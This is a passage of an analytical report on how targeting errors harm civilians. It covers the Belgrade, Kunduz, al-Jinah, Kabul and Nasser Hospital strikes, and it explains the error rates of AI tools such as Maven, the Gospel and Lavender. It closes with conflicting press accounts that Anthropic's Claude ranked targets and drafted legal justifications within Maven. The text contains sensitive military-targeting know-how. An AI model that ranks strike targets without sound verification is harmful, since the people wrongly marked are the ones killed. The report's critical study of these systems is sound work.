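According to Bontrager, intelligence pointed to a meeting on 14 March and again the next day. On 16 March, surveillance showed people gathering in the expected building. Staff handled it as a fleeting target and had only hours to prepare the strike. Some of them had recognised a small mosque next door, and others suspected that the target and the larger building attached to it were also religious. None of the three buildings was on the no-strike list, and the officer who approved the strike heard none of these suspicions. Some key people were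 replaced during those hours without properly passing on what they knew. Bontrager also found that the "red team", the experts whose job is to question the analysis, had not challenged it enough, and wanted an almost argumentative atmosphere.

The no-strike rules contributed to the error because they did not strictly require staff to list unfinished buildings. Bontrager recommended protecting such buildings according to their intended use. Yet Oakford (2017) reported that Human Rights Watch and two groups that analyse images of such attacks, Bellingcat and Forensic Architecture, had found the mosque fully functional. Local people said it looked unfinished because money was short.

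Whether the people inside were lawful targets remains in dispute. Bontrager estimated that the strike killed about two dozen men at an al-Qaeda meeting and probably harmed one civilian, a small person whom the approving officer had known about beforehand. He told reporters his team had found "zero credible evidence" against the intelligence (Military Times, 2017), but the team did not visit the site or interview anyone who had been there.

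A UN commission of inquiry, reporting to the UN Human Rights Council that August, counted 38 dead, including five boys. People it interviewed described a religious gathering held every Thursday, with prayers, a lesson and a meal. The commission found no support for the claim that it was an al-Qaeda meeting, though it could not rule out that some members of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist armed group, had attended. In June, The Intercept had reported local accounts that the dead included guest speakers from Tablighi Jamaat, a nonviolent missionary movement. If so, analysts may have seen visitors arriving for a religious talk and taken them for militant leaders.

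The commission concluded that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions, partly because staff had three days' notice and did not use it to verify what went on in the building. Human Rights Watch (2017) thought a proper analysis would probably have revealed the mosque, the lecture or the coming prayers. An article in Lawfare objected that the commission had turned a duty to take feasible precautions into an absolute duty to avoid or minimise civilian harm. That objection concerns the legal standard and does not change the main factual failure, which was that the officer who approved the strike did not know the building was part of a mosque complex.

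Labeling the building correctly might not have saved the people inside. Bontrager said that striking a listed building would have required higher-level approval, which he thought would not have been difficult to get if al-Qaeda was meeting there. The officials reviewing the strike would still have needed to know who was in the building.

### Ambiguous behaviour in Kabul and at Nasser Hospital

On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US missile killed ten members of a family in Kabul, including an aid worker and seven children, according to ProPublica. US forces were expecting an Islamic State bombing. They had followed the aid worker's car for hours and mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. That November, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the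 tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. The finding weakens the case for simply watching a target for longer, because an observer who expects a bomb may count each new errand as further proof. Along with press reports on other strikes, the case led the Pentagon to create a civilian-harm programme in 2022.

Israeli forces struck Nasser Hospital, a protected site in southern Gaza, twice on 25 August 2025 and claimed that Hamas was using it. According to the military's initial inquiry, quoted in Long War Journal's *IDF conducts inquiry into strikes near Gaza’s Nasser Hospital* (2025), soldiers of the Golani Brigade had identified a camera that Hamas had positioned to observe them and direct attacks. The military also based this conclusion on Hamas's use of hospitals throughout the war and on intelligence about Nasser in particular, according to its statement in The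 Tribune (2025). That history could make it more likely that the camera belonged to Hamas, but it cannot show who owned it.

A camera at the hospital could also have belonged to a journalist. Witnesses and health officials told the Associated Press that the first strike killed a Reuters cameraman who was filming live (*Israeli military says strikes on Gaza hospital targeted a Hamas camera*, 2025). The military did not immediately explain why it struck twice, and it gave no evidence for its claim that six of the dead were militants. L'Orient Today's *Visual evidence upends Israel’s official story for deadly attack on Nasser hospital* (2025) put the toll at 22, including five journalists, and reported that a Reuters analysis of visual evidence contradicted the Israeli account.

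The failed check is harder to identify than in the American cases because the Israeli military released its findings after a single day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the chief of staff acknowledged gaps, including over the ammunition used. Unpacked's *Why did Israeli tank fire hit Nasser Hospital in Gaza?* cites Israeli media reports that the troops had permission for a precision drone strike but fired four tank shells. Top commanders must approve attacks on hospitals, and it was unclear who had approved the shells.

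The military said soldiers spotted the camera, and there appears to be no public evidence that AI played a role. AI could still have been involved, since armed forces seldom disclose which software they use.

### How often misidentification causes the harm

Attackers can harm civilians by striking the wrong place, or by striking the right place when civilians are nearby. AI-supplied identification mainly affects the first kind of harm, so how much it could help depends partly on how common that kind is.

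Hamre gave the House committee a count for the Kosovo campaign. In attacks on more than 900 targets with over 24,000 bombs and missiles, he reported 30 instances of unintended damage:

| Cause | Instances |
|---|---|
| Intended target hit, but civilians killed as well | 10 |
| Human error that identified the wrong target | 3 |
| Mechanical failure | 2 |
| Human or mechanical error, not yet determined | 14 |
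| Chinese embassy, a valid target placed in the wrong building | 1 |

On these figures, misidentification caused at least 4 of the 30 instances, or 13 per cent. If every undetermined case was also a misidentification, the share would be 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. The range is too wide to show whether misidentification was a minor cause of harm or the main one. Hamre gave these figures in July 1999, about a month into the review, and he counted incidents, which can differ greatly in how many people they kill.

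Hamre also said that the embassy was the only one of the 900 targets that staff had misidentified while developing the target, and that the system for locating targets appeared to have worked for 99.9 per cent of them. That figure is a poor human benchmark for AI because it counts only the errors that came to light. The US military knew within hours that it had bombed an embassy, but a family whose house was wrongly listed as a command post would have had much more trouble proving the mistake. The figure also mixes easy and hard cases. Hamre said that a railway yard or an oil refinery is relatively easy to locate from a picture, while an office building in a city is dramatically harder.

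Later strikes show how much such statistics depend on who compiles them. In the US account, the al-Jinah strike hit a valid target and probably harmed one civilian, whose presence the approving officer had weighed in advance. A count based on military files would therefore classify the harm as a known collateral risk. If the UN commission is right about the gathering, the strike was a misidentification that killed 38 people.

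Military files may also miss some cases altogether. ProPublica quotes an analysis by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Pentagon, which found that US leaders in the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa too often "waved off reports of civilian casualties". Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told ProPublica that every command's first reaction was to deny having killed civilians. Official figures therefore probably make human targeting look more accurate than it was. Such denials would also make strikes that relied on AI look more accurate, so a fair comparison needs outside investigation of both.

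### Five kinds of failure

The errors in these cases fall into five types, and most of the strikes involved more than one.

| Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Wrong location | Belgrade: an approximate method placed the directorate in the embassy. Kunduz: the crew chose a building that did not match the coordinates. |
| Stale record | Belgrade: the databases held the embassy's address from before 1996. |
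| No-strike list not consulted or incomplete | Kunduz: the hospital was listed, but the crew did not check. al-Jinah: staff had not listed the mosque. |
| Ambiguous behaviour misread | Kunduz: nine men walking about. Kabul: a day of errands. Possibly al-Jinah and Nasser: a gathering and a camera. |
| Contrary report not passed on | Belgrade: an officer's doubts. al-Jinah: analysts' suspicions that the complex was religious. |

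In Belgrade, Kunduz and al-Jinah, someone on the American side knew or suspected what the site was before the attack. Better sensors would have done little to identify the embassy in Belgrade because, according to Tenet, satellite images showed no flags, seals or clear markings. Comparing the aim point with the no-strike list would have flagged the Kunduz strike, and that check requires no machine learning.

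Press accounts suggest that an outdated record also contributed to the Minab strike. Such errors are harder to catch because every tool that draws on the record repeats them, and only information from outside the database can correct them.

Misreading people's behaviour may be the hardest error to prevent, because the people watching in Kabul had hours of video and still reached the wrong conclusion. A machine-learning system that labels the same video would help only if it could tell an errand from an attack more reliably than they did, and its users were willing to accept answers they did not expect.

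## What image-recognition models get right and wrong

The U.S. military did not use Project Maven's software in the Kabul strike of August 2021, which killed ten people. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that a member of the Maven team later claimed the victims would have lived if the Pentagon had applied AI to its drone video feeds without delay. That is doubtful, because Maven's engineers designed the software to find and label objects, and the observers in Kabul had found the car but misread the driver's errands.

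Object detection was nevertheless a sensible place to start. According to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), drones were producing video far faster than analysts could process it.

### From labelled pictures to an alert

A detector is a model that locates objects in an image and classifies them by type. To build one, people draw a box around each object in thousands of images and give it a class such as "tank" or "truck". The untrained model is given the same images, and its boxes and classes are close to random. A formula measures how far they are from the human labels, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the gap. After many repetitions, engineers test the model on labelled images that were not used in training.

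In use, the model outputs many candidate boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold and turns the rest into alerts. The Maven Smart System shows detected objects in yellow boxes on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The article *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. Those outlines presumably come from the no-strike lists and have the same gaps.

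Labelling has been a persistent weakness. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms had varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

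More money may not solve the problem of labelling buildings. A labeller can recognise a tank in an image, but needs another source to tell whether a long two-storey block is a barracks. If that source is a database with an outdated entry, the model will learn the mistake, and testing against the same labels will count it as a correct answer.

A detector can also output only the classes that its designers gave it. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson described an early project that had hoped to tell men, women and children apart. Microsoft found finer distinctions too hard and cut its model's classes to two, people and vehicles. The detail needed to tell objects apart could be as small as three pixels. Practised human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. Manson stressed that the case does not represent today's models.

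### Measuring a detector

Press reports tend to give a detector's "accuracy" as one percentage, which doesn't distinguish missed targets from false alarms. Engineers measure the two separately. Sensitivity is the share of real military objects that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of civilian objects that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are right.

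Accuracy, the share of all objects labelled correctly, is a poor measure of reliability when targets are rare. If one building in 100 is military, a program that labelled every building civilian would be 99 per cent accurate but never find a target.

Lowering a model's confidence threshold makes it detect more of the real targets, but also mistake more civilian sites, such as schools, for targets. Choosing the threshold therefore involves the same judgement as the strike decision, about how bad it is to hit a school compared with missing a barracks. A contractor who sets the default value may not realise they are making that judgement.

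Calibration, the match between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right, is a separate property, and a model can be badly calibrated. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, with a confidence score of 90 per cent. Military Times, citing his remarks to Defense One, reports that Major General Daniel Simpson called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An officer who required 90 per cent certainty and relied on the model's score would have been wrong on about three targets in four.

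### Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a model scans a city of 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent, so it flags 90 of the military buildings and misses 10. Its false-positive rate is only 5 per cent, but there are 9,900 civilian buildings, so it wrongly flags 495 of them. Of its 585 alerts, 90 are correct, which is a precision of about 15 per cent.

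The general formula, where m is the share of buildings that are military, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, is

precision = (s × m) / (s × m + f × (1 − m))

With the sensitivity held at 90 per cent, the results vary enormously:

| Military buildings among 10,000 | False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
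| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent without losing sensitivity takes a better model. Raising the threshold alone could also reach the lower rate, but the model would miss more targets. If sensitivity fell to 60 per cent, precision would be about 55 per cent, and 40 of the 100 military buildings would go unflagged. For an alert alone to justify 90 per cent certainty, the model could wrongly flag no more than roughly one civilian building in a thousand.

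The first and last rows describe the same model in different surroundings. Half the buildings in a large military complex might be military, but the share is far lower in almost every city. Precision measured on a test collection full of military sites will therefore overstate how precise the model is over a city.

Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, discuss a version of this reasoning that US planners apply to the Pacific. Once merchant ships have had time to leave an area, nearly every ship still there is hostile, so a model that merely detects ships may be good enough. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, reports Manson as saying that a miss in a city hits civilians rather than water, as it would at sea. A city also has far more civilian objects that a model could mistake for targets.

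The same shift makes a model's scores misleading. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a test collection in which half the buildings are military, the buildings it scores at 0.9 include nine military ones for every civilian one. In the city of 10,000, civilian buildings outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so the buildings with that score include only 9 military ones for every 99 civilian ones. A building scored at 0.9 then has about an 8 per cent probability of being military, even if the buildings look just like those in the test. Staff can correct for this if they know what mix of buildings the engineers tested on and roughly how common military buildings are in the area.

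A detector with low precision can still be useful. An analyst with 585 buildings to examine is much better off than one with 10,000, as long as everyone treats an alert as a reason to look and not as an identification.

### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known figures on Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports from these data that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* specifies that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army unit that used Maven in live-fire exercises. The figures are now out of date, since they describe models from 2024 or earlier.

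The accuracy figures were hard to interpret even then, because neither account separates missed objects from false alarms. The 60 per cent could be Maven's sensitivity, meaning it missed four objects in ten, or its precision, meaning four alerts in ten were wrong. Missed objects would frustrate a commander but would not by themselves endanger a school.

The human figure of 84 per cent also needs care, and is best read as the result of one unit on one set of tests. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also thought it unfair to compare models with humans, because a model can search areas that no human could cover and pass what it finds to a person to check.

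Accounts of the first deployments seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, a week into combat trials, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80 per cent accuracy. Yet Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Different terrain or software versions may explain the gap. A single model could also produce both figures, because it can label 80 per cent of objects correctly and still raise mostly false alarms if most objects in view are of no interest. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the early use of AI in Somalia reduced harm to people on the ground.

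Official statements since 2024 have tended to focus on speed and volume. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, speaking as director of the NGA, told an industry audience that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He also said the best measure of a year's progress was "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models produce their outputs, and reported an 80 per cent improvement in their delay. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports his statement that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in the past year.

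Neither number is evidence of accuracy, because a fast answer can be wrong. Whitworth also said his agency handles millions of detections a day. If it handled just one million, and 99 per cent were labelled correctly, 10,000 would still be wrong every day.

He did announce that his agency had begun accrediting models against common standards, which could eventually produce better evidence. It had approved two models, one of which Maven uses. But outsiders can learn little from accreditation unless the agency publishes the underlying error rates by region and type of object.

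In 2023, the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But in the most recent outside assessment, which is qualitative, Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". Much of what the public knows about Maven's performance comes from her reporting, and Kraus acknowledges that her military sources may sometimes have given her a selective view.

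### Unfamiliar places, bad weather and camouflage

A detector works best on images that resemble its training data. Maven's first models were trained mostly on drone footage of the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green, their accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognise tanks, could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and missed objects in the snow. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

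The Americans responded by gathering more satellite images, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. According to Bateman and Manson, they called Microsoft and Amazon to have algorithms retrained overnight. Scores began to recover, though Manson says the whole process took time.

That episode shows that engineers can repair a model when they have plenty of examples with obvious labels. Such examples are rarely available for civilian buildings. Someone has to find out which buildings in an unfamiliar country are clinics or schools, and label enough of them to train on. A military in a hurry will probably do that work last. The model could then recognise the enemy's tanks well but still be poor at recognising local civilian buildings, and an overall accuracy score based on vehicles would not reveal that weakness.

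Changes in weather can make a model less accurate. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, recounts that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted, and worked with its developers to improve it. They were able to do this during a series of exercises that brought users and developers together and included practice targets. In a war, staff seldom learn the true identity of everything a model has labelled, so a decline may be harder to spot. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray on the lens can also be enough to interrupt tracking.

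Camouflage mainly causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works well in massive offensives, when equipment is in the open. Camouflage endangers civilian sites less directly. If an army hides its vehicles in sheds and under ordinary roofs, a shed becomes a possible sign of a target, and staff who lower the detection threshold to find the hidden vehicles will get more false alarms from ordinary sheds.

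### Recognising what a building is for

A barracks and a secondary school may both have long blocks with regular windows around an open yard, behind a wall, with a sports pitch next to them. The windows are not visible from directly above. The early accuracy figure of 80 per cent included building types, but Trajectory Magazine does not break it down by type.

Models can use clues from a site's surroundings. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* explains that Maven highlights significant changes in the location of military equipment, and that a build-up may indicate a new or newly active base. This works better for detecting an army's arrival than its departure. Armoured vehicles parked outside a block are good evidence that soldiers are using it, but troops who expect an attack disperse, so barracks they still use will look as quiet as barracks they have left.

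Comparing old and new images can reveal that a military site has been converted to civilian use if the conversion changed the site physically. A new playground, a separate entrance or a wall across a compound may show up. If a health ministry takes over an army clinic, or a school moves into an unaltered headquarters, the only visible difference may be the people going in and out. Even a visible change can be ambiguous. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the school in Minab from the neighbouring naval compound went up between 2013 and 2016. A model could flag the new wall, but someone would still have to find out why it was there, since armies also build walls inside their own bases.

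Suppose such a comparison covers 1,000 buildings recorded as barracks, of which 150 have passed into civilian use. The software detects a change at 40 per cent of the converted buildings and at 10 per cent of the working barracks, where the army has only added a garage or a fence. It therefore flags 60 converted buildings and 85 working barracks. A flagged building has a 41 per cent chance of being in civilian use, which is ample reason to investigate.

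Of the 855 buildings without a flag, 90 have been converted to civilian use. The absence of a flag lowers the chance that a building is in civilian use only from 15 per cent to about 11 per cent, so staff would be badly mistaken to read "no change detected" as confirmation that it is a barracks.

Vision-language models take an image and a question in ordinary words, so an analyst could ask whether a building might be a school and what in the picture suggests it. They are not confined to a short list of classes and could combine small clues, such as a painted yard and a row of buses. But a fluent explanation does not add information missing from the image. Staff would need a track record for these answers, as they do for a detector's scores.

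Bateman and Manson discuss Maven's language models as tools that speed up decisions, not as tools that find targets through computer vision. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, who said that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and identify patterns over time. That could reveal things no single image shows, such as traffic that stops at weekends. But if a detector labelled a school bus as a military truck every morning, the language model might compound the mistake by reporting a regular military convoy. CSIS gives no figures for how well these tools recognise a building's use.

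### Where machines do better than people

The clearest advantage of image-recognition models is the volume of imagery they can review. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from its satellites. No person will ever look at most of those images, so the alternative to a mediocre detector is often no review at all. This capacity also matters for protecting civilians, because a model can recheck every building on a target list each time a satellite passes over, which a staff of analysts cannot do.

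Models sometimes detect what people miss. Kraus and Hendrix both recount that during a live US raid in Somalia, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. The case is persuasive because someone could check the result on the spot.

Image-recognition models also avoid the burnout and fatigue-driven errors that, according to Trajectory Magazine, the tedium of sorting imagery causes in people. Their output can still be inconsistent, however. Hendrix's interview describes how the first Maven detections flickered on and off because the software assessed each video frame separately and might detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next. Operators found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the system.

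An analyst who mistakes one school for a barracks may identify the next one correctly, but a model that makes the same mistake is likely to repeat it at every school built to a similar plan. Engineers can at least look for such errors before any fighting starts. They could run the model on images of a few hundred known schools and clinics in a country, count how many it labels as military, and give the commander that number along with the alerts.

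## Systems that propose and rank targets

A detector labels objects in one image, while software that proposes targets combines many kinds of data to infer, for example, that a particular house belongs to a militant commander. The software's mistakes are harder to spot because the house may look like every other house in the street.

### From scattered reports to a proposed target

The software must first work out which records from different sources concern the same person, phone or building. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, lists some of the material that Israel's targeting directorate combines: drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, open-source information and records of how people move. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, gives the example of software that can suggest a location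 to an analyst when several reports on a militant mention it. In Gaza, that location would probably be the militant's family home.

Every such link can be wrong, and a picture of the targeted building would not reveal the error. Suppose three links are each 90 per cent likely to be right: that a man belongs to an armed group, that a certain phone is his, and that the phone is in a certain building. If they are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.

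Next, a model scores each candidate. Engineers supply examples of known militants or military sites, and the model is trained to find features that are more common among them than in the rest of the population. The score measures how closely a candidate resembles those examples. It should not be treated as a probability unless it has been checked against cases whose true status is known.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) identifies the technique behind one Israeli tool as positive unlabelled learning. The training data cover people whom the military already links to an armed group and a much larger number whose status is unknown, but no group of confirmed civilians. Any estimate of how often the model wrongly flags a civilian therefore depends on assumptions about how many militants are among the unlabelled people and whether they resemble the known ones. Human Rights Watch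 considers the method inadequate for identifying lawful targets and says it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That may be too harsh, since the technique can work when its assumptions hold, but staff have few ways to test those assumptions during a war.

Staff then set a cut-off score above which a candidate becomes a proposed target, and rank the proposals. The ranking usually reflects a target's value as well as the certainty of its identification. If software multiplies the two, a suspected headquarters worth 10 points and identified with 40 per cent certainty scores 4, while a depot worth 3 points and identified with 95 per cent certainty scores 2.85. The headquarters ranks first although its identification is less certain, so a high rank is not evidence of a sound identification.

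### What happens when staff lower the cut-off

Most sites in a city are civilian, and some of them resemble military sites a little. A strict cut-off excludes most of these. The following invented figures show what a looser one lets in:

| Score | Military sites | Civilian sites | Civilian share at this score | Civilian share of the whole list down to this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
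| 80–89 | 400 | 400 | 50% | 28% |
| 70–79 | 300 | 1,200 | 80% | 52% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 adds 700 real targets and 1,600 civilian sites. An error rate measured at 90 would therefore be badly wrong at 70.

The danger is greater when a force has already struck the top of its list. If commanders ask for more targets the next day and staff lower the cut-off score to 80, the new proposals score between 80 and 89. Half of them are civilian, although the list as a whole is still 72 per cent correct.

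### The Gospel

Israel's best-known system for proposing buildings as targets is the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. The Israeli military (IDF) first used it in operations in 2021. The IDF (2024) says the software combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. An analyst must then examine the suggestion and its sources, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target.

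The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call gave a much harsher account in November 2023. According to Common Dreams, they interviewed seven current and former intelligence officials, all anonymous. The Longreads extract, *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), reports that the Gospel could generate targets almost automatically. Its title comes from a former intelligence officer's description of what the system made possible.

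The speed of these tools is undisputed. Human Rights Watch notes that Israeli officers have publicly credited them with producing as many targets in days as used to take a year. In November 2023, the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The US radio station WYSU (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December. The military told the public that the Gospel also reduced civilian casualties, but critics considered this unproven. None of these accounts gives an error rate for the system.

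Some of the target categories that the Gospel reportedly covers raise a problem that better software could not solve. Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, lists tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are large civilian structures, which current and former intelligence analysts say the military attacked to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Shocking civilians is not a military advantage under the law of war. If buildings were chosen for that purpose, software could apply the criterion perfectly and still propose protected sites.

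### Lavender and its 10 per cent error rate

Lavender rates people, but it matters for protected sites because the strikes that followed its ratings hit homes. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, which the air force could then bomb. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool that does this.

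A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features such a system might use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The last two are weak signs of militancy in a war that has displaced most of the population, because civilians also lose their phones and homes.

The known militants were probably poor examples for the software too. The military wanted it to find junior members, but one senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. The examples therefore probably over-represented senior members.

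The 10 per cent error rate comes from a check that the officers dated to about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The military then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. For a sample of 300, the margin of sampling error would be only three or four percentage points either way.

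It is less certain what counted as a correct answer. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so affiliation could include a police officer or a civil defence worker, who would normally be a civilian. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, more than 10 per cent of the people marked were not lawful targets.

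The cut-off for marking someone as a target also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. At looser settings, Lavender began marking police and civil defence personnel. The list peaked at 37,000 people, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. If staff had measured that rate at a stricter setting, the true number was probably larger.

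B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. It is unclear whether the sample check would have caught these mistakes.

He still defended the approach, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgement, but his comparison is untested because there is no published error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender.

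### What the Israeli military disputes

The IDF says claims that these tools select targets autonomously, or that it uses them to strike unlawfully, are "completely false". It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references intelligence, and denies that being listed in it is enough to make someone a target. Its spokesman, quoted in Space War, said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every such target. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described reviews of about 20 seconds.

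Both accounts could be partly true, since the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did under pressure. They are harder to reconcile on whether Lavender rates people. In footage +972 Magazine obtained of a private 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and stressed that humans made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology. If it was Lavender, the military's term "database" omits its most important function, which is rating people.

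The lecture and the military's statements show that Israel had software for ranking people and for suggesting buildings. The 10 per cent figure, the 37,000 names and the lowered cut-off rest on anonymous testimony. The officers disagreed about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended around the time the military approved Lavender's lists. Another said the tracking of everyone Lavender had marked began weeks later, as ground troops entered Gaza. The number of homes bombed because of a Lavender rating is therefore very uncertain.

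Outsiders have not been able to settle these questions. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools. It sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 but had received no answers when it published *Gaza* (2024). The Barcelona research institute IEMed (2025) noted that the IDF had still given no access to the systems, but concluded from the available information that Israel was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Without one, the model could repeat a mistake that staff had discovered after a strike.

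By 2026, Israel was using newer systems in its war with Iran and in Lebanon. *Seconds that save lives*, a Ynetnews article based largely on an interview with the commander of the military's main software unit, describes two of them. Loham links a bank of targets to the available aircraft, munitions and fuel, and Genie, a chatbot, summarises classified documents and advises commanders. The article reports strikes on more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, but it gives no accuracy figures and does not describe Genie as proposing targets.

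### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System is used both to propose targets and to plan strikes on them. On Democracy Now!, Katrina Manson likened it to Google Earth for war, with a map of white dots that each show a location's coordinates and elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs. Several of these may repeat the same database entry, so they can't be counted as 150 independent checks.

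Maven helps staff select targets from this material and matches them with weapons. Military Times reports that it also generates strike packages, the sets of forces and munitions for an attack. Unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that preparing target lists used to take hours, and that in the lead-up to the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

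Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks during the Iran war. If that person worked eight hours every day, each target took a little over three minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product and did not specify which tasks he was counting. But at anything like that pace, the planner could not have read the intelligence behind each target.

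Suggesting a weapon does not test the identification, because the suggestion is based on the existing description of the target. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. A school listed as a military site, as in Minab, can therefore stay on the target list and be matched with a weapon without Maven malfunctioning.

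In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo designating Maven a program of record, a status that brings steady funding from Congress. Military Times, relaying Reuters, reported that the memo also pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt Maven by September. Maven had more than 25,000 accounts by the end of March, according to Manson. An opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that it displayed the target on a map.

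### What Claude did

Maven has also included Anthropic's language model Claude. Albergotti reported that Claude summarised documents. Several other accounts describe a larger role, including Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks.

| Account | Reported role | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti | Claude scanned and summarised documents | Largely unnamed former officials and people familiar with the campaign |
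| Military Times | Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications | None given for this claim |
| *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* | Maven and Claude processed intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets | The Washington Post |
| Human Rights Watch | Maven with Claude identified priority targets and helped select munitions | Arms Control Today and DefenseScoop |
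| Ynetnews | Claude identified targets on a large scale | A dispute between Anthropic and the US military |

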